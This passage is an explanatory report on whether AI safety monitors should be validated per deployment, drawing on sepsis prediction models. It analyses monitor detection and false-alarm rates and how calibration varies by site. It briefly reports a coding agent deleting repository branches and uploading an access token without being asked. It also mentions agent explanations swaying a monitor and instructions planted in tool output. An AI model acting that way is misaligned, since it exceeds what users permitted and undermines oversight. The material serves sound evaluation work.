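# Should AI safety monitors be validated for each deployment or once for all? Lessons from clinical prediction tools

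## What is a safety monitor, and what would it mean to validate one?

A safety monitor is software that scores an AI system's inputs, reasoning or behavior and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm may block an action, end a conversation or send the case to a human reviewer. Developers run monitors alongside their models because safety training is not enough. Users find wordings that get past a model's refusals, and a model can do damage during an ordinary task.

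A deployment is one setting in which an AI system runs, with its own users, tools, rules and mix of tasks, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot or a software firm's coding agent. A developer could test a monitor once and offer it to both companies as a finished product, or each company could test it on its own traffic and adjust it based on the results. Hospitals face the same choice with software that predicts which patients will develop a disease or die, and medical statisticians were debating it well before chatbots came into wide use.

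### A coding agent and its monitor

Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding agent, a language model that can run commands, edit files and send data over the network without a person typing each step. Nearly everything the agent does is harmless, but occasionally it does something nobody asked for. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists several such incidents among Anthropic's own staff. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

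Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the programmer to approve each command before it runs. Users accept 93% of these requests, and people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Auto mode instead uses a monitor, a second language model, to check actions before they run. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check, but nearly everything else goes through it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode had become the default setting by August 2026.

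*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which part of the record it receives, how often it checks, and how it turns that input into a suspicion score. The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the monitor to approve a bad command, and withholds tool output because an attacker could plant instructions in it.

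This is an example of a language model reviewing a whole transcript. It compares the latest action with everything the user has asked for in the session. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Such a reviewer can take context into account, but each check requires another call to a language model.

A guard model is a language model that a developer has trained or instructed to judge whether text or an action breaks a policy. Older safety classifiers learn the policy implicitly from thousands of labelled examples, so changing it means retraining them. The guard model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) instead reads a written policy along with the content it judges, so a video-game forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still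 do better. Some recent guard models also take in an agent's whole run, so they overlap with transcript reviewers.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers (activations) that the model computes for each word or word fragment. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule for an alarm as

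σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X stands for the activations, f is a function learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe itself is the only extra cost, whereas a second language model of similar ability could double the bill. Google already runs probes on Gemini.

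Probes used to be the less accurate option, but that may be changing. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test on hacking-related sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. They calibrated the probe to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The probe was trained on labels produced by the same kind of procedure as the test labels, which probably gave it some advantage over a general-purpose model.

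### Scores, thresholds and errors

When a monitor scores an action, it can flag a dangerous one, miss a dangerous one, flag a harmless one or let a harmless one pass. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A monitor's operating point is the pair of rates it has at its chosen threshold.

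Auto mode has a simple version of this trade-off. Its first stage gives only a yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and flags 8.5% of harmless actions while missing 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage then reconsiders the flagged actions, reasoning step by step. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

The final false-alarm rate rests on better evidence than the final miss rate. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, but had only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses. With so few, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

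Researchers often compare monitors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Medical papers often call it the c-statistic. It measures discrimination, or how well the scores rank true cases above harmless ones. An AUROC of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen true case outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 90% of the time; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC's weakness is that it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and nobody runs a monitor at all of them at once. Pramod and colleagues therefore also report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 10%, reasoning that a company can stop or investigate only a small fraction of harmless work.

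Good ranking also doesn't show that the scores mean what they appear to mean. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of dying will die. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of two million British patients that compared two models of heart-disease risk. Their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776, so they ranked patients almost equally well. But doctors who treated every man with a predicted risk of 20% or more would have treated 110 men in every 1,000 under one model and 206 under the other, which overestimated risk. Some AI monitors give suspicion scores from 1 to 10 that are not meant as probabilities, and an 8 has no definite meaning until somebody counts how many of the actions that scored 8 were dangerous.

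The person who answers an alarm mostly wants to know how likely it is to be real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the operating point and also on prevalence, the share of all cases that are true cases. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for prevalence. True alarms then make up d × p of all actions, and false alarms make up f × (1 − p), so

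PPV = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Take auto mode's figures, d = 0.83 and f = 0.004, and assume for illustration that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 83 | 400 |
| No alarm | 17 | 99,500 |

Of the 483 alarms, 83 are true, so the PPV is 17%. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a PPV of 68%. A developer who does not know how often dangerous actions occur at a customer's site therefore cannot tell that customer how likely an alarm is to be true. Test sets make this worse because misuse is far more common in them than in real traffic. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid the popular F1 score, which combines PPV with the detection rate.

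### What medicine means by validation

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate a risk. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of a future event. Well-known examples estimate the risk of heart disease, hip fracture or death after cardiac surgery. Some run continuously on hospital records, such as the sepsis models that alert staff when a patient's risk rises.

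Clinical prediction tools closely resemble the coding agent's monitor. In both cases, software turns a record into a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold, and then someone has to respond. True cases are often rare, and false alarms use up attention. The developer has usually worked with data from somewhere other than where the tool will run. These similarities hold even though patients differ from software agents in other ways, such as not trying to evade the alarm.

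Medical researchers distinguish several kinds of validation. Internal validation measures performance on the population that supplied the development data, for instance by testing on patients held back from development. External validation uses data from another place or time. Local validation uses data from the place where staff will use the tool. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that even a good external result is only a snapshot, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They cite a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. By the formula above, a tool with the same detection and false-alarm rates at both kinds of centre would still have a larger share of false alarms among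 its alarms at the non-specialist centres. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation study before a hospital starts to use a model.

An AI monitor's test results also describe its performance only on the data tested. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that one of Meta's guard models caught 85% of the violations in one test set and 54% of the attacks in another, at nearly the same false-alarm rate.

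Validating an AI monitor also has to cover more than the accuracy of its scores. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators check how much of an agent's activity the monitor covers and whether an alarm leads to escalation and review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex, which checks an action only when it would take the agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer, which denied 7 of the other 720. The reviewer's detection rate therefore doesn't cover harm done inside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings.

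### What can be shared and what can be local

People tend to put the choice as one between a universal monitor, with the same weights, policy and threshold everywhere, and a deployment-specific one. In practice a company can make the choice separately for each of at least five things:

- The validation evidence, meaning the data on which somebody measured the monitor's performance. A company that adopts auto mode can rely on the figures from Anthropic's employees or collect its own.
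- The threshold. A company can copy the developer's cut-off score. It can also copy the developer's target, say 5% false alarms, and look for the cut-off that meets it on local traffic, which may be a different number.
- The calibration, or the rule that converts a raw score into a probability. Recalibration means correcting the scores or the threshold for a new place or time without building a new tool.
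- The written policy, which fixes what counts as a violation.
- The model weights, the numbers that training sets inside the monitor.

The policy is the part that companies most clearly need to adapt. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGuard* that the same action can violate one organisation's rules and be acceptable under another's. Uploading a file to a cloud folder is routine if the folder belongs to the company and a leak if it does not, and central testing cannot reveal which. Auto mode accommodates these differences with three slots for local rules, covering which systems to trust, what to block and what to exempt. Its instructions on how to interpret an action and the user's consent are the same for every customer. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that his one adjustment was to stop the monitor from approving messages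 to other people.

A guard model works on text, so a company can use the same one with many different AI models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) explains that a probe depends on the internal states of one particular version of one model, and fine-tuning that model (training it further on new data) often degrades the probe. A probe can therefore be universal across all the customers of a single model, but probably not across different models.

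Adjusting a monitor is also separate from validating it. The Garner Health manager changed the policy, and could do so without measuring the monitor's detection rate before or after. The company would then have a customised monitor whose performance nobody had measured since the change. Another company might keep the standard monitor and spend a month measuring how it performs on its own sessions, which would give it a universal monitor with local validation.

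How much a company can safely leave shared depends on four tests. The first is transfer, which asks whether a monitor keeps its detection and false-alarm rates in a deployment that its developer never tested. The second is upkeep, which asks whether the monitor keeps working under drift (changes over time in the cases, the monitored model or the outcomes) and whether anyone would notice if it stopped. The third is whether the people who receive the alerts get few enough false alarms to keep responding. The fourth is responsibility, meaning who has the data, skill and motive to validate the monitor. A local monitor has to pass the same tests and may have less data to test on. Anthropic, with its own staff using the product, had 52 real dangerous actions to test on, and most companies will have fewer.

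## What did hospitals learn from using prediction models built elsewhere?

The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in medicine, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals and has offered the model in two versions. Version 1 used the same fixed coefficients for every customer, while hospitals can train version 2 on their own patients' records. Researchers have run both versions on the same patients, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of local training because Epic changed several other things at the same time.

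Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the body's organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Treatment works better when it starts early, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious. No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers judge afterwards from the records, using one of several competing definitions. Their choice of definition greatly affects the results.

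### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic derived the weights from the pooled data of three healthcare organizations. It let customers choose the score that would trigger an alert, and suggested one between 5 and 8. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical center, chose 6.

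Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, which had not supplied any of Epic's development data, and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so the PPV was 12%, and about 17% of hospitalizations without sepsis triggered a false alarm.

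Many true alerts were also of little use because doctors had already acted. Only 183 alerts concerned a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the fall from roughly 0.8 to 0.63 to a difference in definitions rather than to the model's move to a new hospital. He did not think that Epic had miscalculated: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

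Dutta and colleagues cite a study at a different hospital that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, much as Epic had, and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. Part of the drop at Michigan therefore probably came from the stricter definition of sepsis and would have appeared even at the three organizations where Epic built the model.

### Warnings that came after the doctor

Kamran and colleagues went further into the question of timing. They took 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020 and calculated version 1's accuracy three times, changing only which of its scores they counted:

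| Scores counted | AUROC | Detection rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital, patients and model, yet the AUROC ranges from very good to slightly worse than chance. The last row matters most to a doctor because a warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. In 85% of the Michigan hospitalizations with sepsis, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria.

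Kamran and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as a predictor partly explains version 1's drop in performance. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, so the model's measured accuracy partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage. Missing data could also contribute, since any model will do worse early in a hospital stay, when the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded scores made after treatment began, while version 1's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The shortage of early data seems to account for more than half of version 1's drop, and leakage could plausibly explain the rest.

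An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, that several organizations had studied the same model under different workflows and published on its benefits to patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one before-and-after study of this kind, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from version 1. However, that study identified patients from billing codes, and a hospital in the middle of a sepsis campaign may well record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

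The labels can also make an AI monitor look better than it is, as they probably did for the cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built. Repeating the test at another company would not reveal the problem if the same procedure produced that company's labels.

### One model, different hospitals

Location still mattered. Researchers from three universities compared version 1's performance across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters (summarized in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Another comparison applied a single definition of sepsis at four health systems and found that version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

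When Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the sepsis model inside one health system, its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The model probably did worse in intensive care because sicker patients are harder to tell apart. Most people in an emergency department do not have sepsis and are easy for a model to rank low, but nearly everybody in intensive care has abnormal vital signs.

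Van Calster and colleagues point out that AUROC tends to be lower where patients resemble each other. They cite a test of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 elsewhere. Roughly a third of that fall came from the new patients being more alike. A model's AUROC can therefore drop at a new hospital even if its predictions for each individual patient are as good as before. A buyer cannot tell from the lower AUROC alone whether the model needs repair or the hospital's patients are harder to tell apart.

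### Version 2 and local training

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. The model now predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ damage. Hospitals can also now fit the model to their own historical records before switching it on. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

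The largest test so far is Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Ohio. All four had tuned version 2 on local data. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and measured everything else at that score.

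| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis among encounters analyzed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% detection | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. It still performed fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were a fairly accurate guide to the hospitals' results.

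The PPVs are still low. At Michigan about seven in eight alerts were false, and even at OHSU about three in four were. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four and the lowest false-positive rate, but its PPV was lower than OHSU's or Emory's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

The row of scores is the strongest evidence in the table against sharing a threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. If Emory had copied Michigan's 14, it would have caught more than 60% but raised more false alarms. Some of this spread may come from the tuning, because each hospital had fitted its own copy of the model, and separately fitted copies may use the 0-to-100 scale differently. Hospitals that train a model locally still need to set the threshold locally, and the training may increase that need.

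These results may slightly overstate version 2's performance, because the hospitals were already using its alerts while the researchers collected data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. A large effect is less likely, because Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, and all four sites had already been using version 1's alerts.

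Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 of the group's encounters from 2023. They then let it score patients for over five months in 2024 without showing the scores to any clinician. The test covered 198,494 encounters, and they judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis:

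| Definition | Main use | Prevalence | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Federal reporting of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is nearly as wide as that between the worst and best of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. Anyone comparing two hospitals' figures first needs to check that they defined sepsis the same way. The ranking of the definitions also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest PPV, partly because sepsis is more prevalent under that definition. The hospitals had also trained the model on Sepsis-3.

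Measured performance also depends on which patients are included. About 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these were easy to classify as negative. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters. The best-balanced threshold was 18 for the admitted patients and 9 overall, so a single hospital group may want more than one threshold.

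### Was it the tuning?

Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why version 2 did as well at their hospitals as in Epic's own tests. They may be right, but the evidence does not separate the effect of local training from the effects of other changes. When Epic added local training in version 2, it also replaced the algorithm, revised the inputs and changed the outcome label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how version 2 performs without tuning, because all their sites had tuned it.

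Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the untuned "global" version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations in 2024 at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Using the highest relevant score for each hospitalization, they found an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four tuned sites. At Epic's recommended starting threshold of 25, the model detected 62% of sepsis cases with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

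So most of the improvement over version 1 could have come from better construction, which would benefit every customer. The fix for label leakage supports this. If a hospital had retrained version 1 on its own records but kept antibiotics as a predictor and billing codes as the label, it would probably have produced a more exact model of its own doctors' habits.

Tuning may still help, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that recalibrating the model to their own data would improve it. When they evaluate each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC falls to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for their locally trained model over the same eight-hour horizon. The difference might reflect a large benefit from tuning, but Tuttle and colleagues averaged the results for each hour after admission,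 and the studies also differed in their patients and the details of their sepsis definitions. To find out, a hospital would have to run the tuned and untuned versions together on the same patients, which none of these studies did.

Tuning also cannot fix a model that was trained to predict the wrong thing. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, the median true alert from version 2 came 1.9 hours before that point. If the survey is a fair guide, many of those alerts came hours after a doctor should have started antibiotics, however well the model fitted Emory's data.

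### Can anyone validate a model for good?

The Epic model's history supports the view of Van Calster and colleagues that a validation result is only a snapshot. Their clearest evidence of how performance varies between places comes from a model that predicts whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but a hospital considering the model can't tell from that average how well it will work at its own site. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new site's result should fall 19 times out of 20, ran from 0.63 to 0.87, or from poor to very good.

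Calibration was much less certain. A simple measure of calibration is the number of deaths observed divided by the number the model predicted, which should be 1. Across 24 external tests, the pooled ratio was 0.65, meaning that the model generally overestimated the risk. The prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from less than a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many, and could not be confident whether the model would overestimate or underestimate its risk.

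Differences in measurement are harder to spot than differences in patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched cases on hospital details such as scanner make and order priority. The model had apparently learned which scanners were used for patients with fractures, which doesn't help in a hospital that arranges its scanners differently.

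Version 2 of the Epic model depends on blood tests in this way. Its scores in the first hour are unreliable until the laboratory returns a complete blood count, so Epic recommends ignoring them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the 60% detection rate to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A hospital's detection rate therefore depends partly on how fast its laboratory works, which a developer cannot test centrally.

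Van Calster and colleagues strongly favor validation. They want a local study at each hospital, and they want developers to test models at many sites and report how much the results vary. They concede that good results from dozens of varied locations would be "important and reassuring", but they object to treating those results as a guarantee that a model will work at the next one.

### Recurring local validation

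Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. They think hospitals should stop relying on external validation and instead test each model at each site, before using it and regularly afterwards. They call this recurring local validation and borrow it from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor machine-learning models after release and retrain them when performance slips.

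Youssef and colleagues base part of their argument on the inputs that clinical models use. Some are biological, such as a patient's temperature, while others describe how a hospital operates, such as when doctors order a test. A model with operational inputs reflects the routines of the hospitals that supplied its data. They would therefore question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

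*All models are local* (2023), a longer preprint by Youssef and colleagues, argues against relying on external validation from a similar hospital, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two patient populations are. Even two hospitals with the same kinds of patients may have different equipment and procedures. The preprint adds that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its output, which an AUROC from another hospital does not measure.

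In their procedure, the hospital tests the model on its historical records before installing it. The model then runs in what they call silent mode, scoring real patients as they arrive while the software stores the scores without showing them to anyone. Later the hospital compares the scores with what happened to the patients. It can then fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period, turn on the alerts and repeat the test at intervals.

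Running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, catches faults that a test on old records can miss. The model has to work with the data available at that moment, when some laboratory results are late and nurses have not yet filled in some fields. Hidden alerts also cannot change the patients' treatment or the labels. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both ran their tests this way. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their four health systems depended on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

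A silent test does not measure how people respond to alerts. Dutta and colleagues caution that good statistics in a silent period do not necessarily lead to better outcomes for patients. The way alerts are displayed can also affect a model's performance. Many hospitals mute further alerts on a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute at Tufts, the AUROC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, true ones.

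### The case for testing elsewhere first

The basic argument for external validation is that developers' own figures usually overstate a model's performance. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* explains that a model often looks excellent on its development data and does much worse on separate data, even from the same population. An external test can weed out a bad model before hundreds of hospitals each spend months discovering the same fault. An independent test that used a different definition of sepsis exposed the weakness of version 1. A hospital that had validated version 1 on its own patients, using its own billing codes, might well have found an AUROC near 0.8 and kept using it. This makes it hard to accept the suggestion in Youssef and colleagues' preprint that external validation may not even be necessary.

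Local validation is also difficult when a hospital has few cases. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small hospitals that serve mostly rural areas. In more than five months, the two had 11,215 patient encounters, of which 102 met Sepsis-3 and only 19 met SEP-1. Each hospital would need a long silent period to measure a detection rate with any precision. It also could not discover from its own data that the model does worse at hospitals with sicker patients, because that requires comparing many sites.

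The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends external validation with new data from the population in which doctors will use the model. For a hospital buying a model from a distant developer, that amounts to local validation. The two sides still disagree about whether results from other places should count for anything when a hospital decides whether to use a model. The answer depends on how well models perform outside the places where they were built, and one case is more encouraging than that of Epic's first version.

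Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University trained on 2014 and 2015 records from its own hospital in North Carolina and has used in routine care since November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the paper that introduced it, cautioned that lessons from a single center might not carry over to others. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then tested the model on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.882 in Duke's original test data and 0.943 in a later period at Duke. The model therefore ranked patients about as well in Ohio as it had at Duke, even though the Ohio visits took place during a pandemic and more than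 four years after the training data ended.

This result may not generalize far, because the study was retrospective and covered one health system. It included only patients who came through emergency departments, where version 2 of the Epic model also does best. Valan and colleagues also defined sepsis with criteria that the Duke team had developed earlier, so they did not test the model against a different definition. Still, together with the results from the untuned Epic model at Tufts, the study is decent evidence that a model can keep its ability to rank patients in a hospital that contributed nothing to its development, and that version 1's poor performance at Michigan was not inevitable.

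The operating point transferred less well. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier preprint by the same team, reports results with the threshold set separately at each emergency department so that one alert in five was true. The model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department, 71% and 61% at two others, and 27% at the fourth, which had the highest AUROC (0.960). Sepsis was probably rarer there, so even a low false-alarm rate produced many false alarms for each true one. Valan and colleagues advise hospitals to choose the threshold only after a silent trial, in which front-line clinicians check whether they would want to review the patients the model flags.

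## How is a prediction model adjusted to one hospital, and how much data does that take?

Setting a local threshold, as Valan and colleagues advise, is the smallest adjustment a hospital can make to a model built elsewhere. Larger adjustments change the predicted risks, the weight of each risk factor or the whole model. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of advice and found a consensus that researchers should try adjusting a reasonable model before building a new one. Researchers often build new ones anyway. The paper counts about 60 models for breast cancer prognosis and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, many with similar predictors.

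| Adjustment | Fault it repairs | Numbers to estimate | Ranking of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many alerts, or too many missed cases | 1 | Unchanged |
| Shift the intercept | Risks too high or too low on average | 1 | Unchanged |
| Shift and rescale | Risks also too extreme, or not extreme enough | 2 | Unchanged |
| Refit the coefficients | Risk factors that matter more or less here than elsewhere | The intercept and every coefficient | Can change |
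| Retrain or build anew | Missing predictors, or an outcome that works differently here | Every parameter of the model | Can change |

The first three adjustments don't change how the model ranks patients, so they don't change its AUROC. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is trained locally, which puts it in the last row.

### The arithmetic

These methods come from logistic regression, the kind of model that Epic used for version 1:

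logit(p) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … 

Here p is the predicted risk, the x's are facts about the patient, the β's are their weights (coefficients) and α is the intercept, which sets the baseline risk. The logit of p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A correction made to the logit cannot push the risk below 0% or above 100%.

Moving the threshold doesn't change p. A hospital that wants to catch 85% of cases looks for the threshold that would have caught 85% among its own past patients. This can give it the detection rate it wants, but a displayed risk of 20% might still correspond to an actual risk of 10%. That error hardly matters for an alarm, but it matters a great deal to a doctor weighing the risk against a drug's side effects.

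An intercept shift corrects the risks themselves:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% at a hospital where 5% of patients have the event. The logit of 10% is about −2.20 and the logit of 5% is about −2.94, so a is about −0.75. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, adding a changes the logit from −1.39 to −2.13, which lowers the risk to about 11%. A predicted risk of 80% falls to about 65%.

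The −0.75 is an approximation, because shifting every patient's logit by the same amount does not shift the logit of the average risk by exactly that amount. The correct a makes the new predictions average 5%, and a computer finds it by fitting the formula to the hospital's data. For instance, if half the patients had a predicted risk of 2% and the other half 18%, a would be about −0.79.

Shifting the intercept has the same effect on which patients are flagged as changing the alert threshold. If the hospital shifts the intercept by −0.75 and alerts at 20%, it flags the same patients as if it left the model unchanged and alerted at about 35%.

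An intercept shift also removes the average gap between predicted and observed risk when the cause isn't a difference in baseline risk. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* considers patients who receive an effective treatment. The treatment prevents some events, so the model appears to overestimate risk. Shifting the intercept is the right correction if doctors assign treatment at random and the treatment helps everyone to the same degree. But if doctors mainly treat high-risk patients, the shift also lowers the predictions for untreated patients, so the model underestimates their risk.

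The next adjustment adds a slope:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

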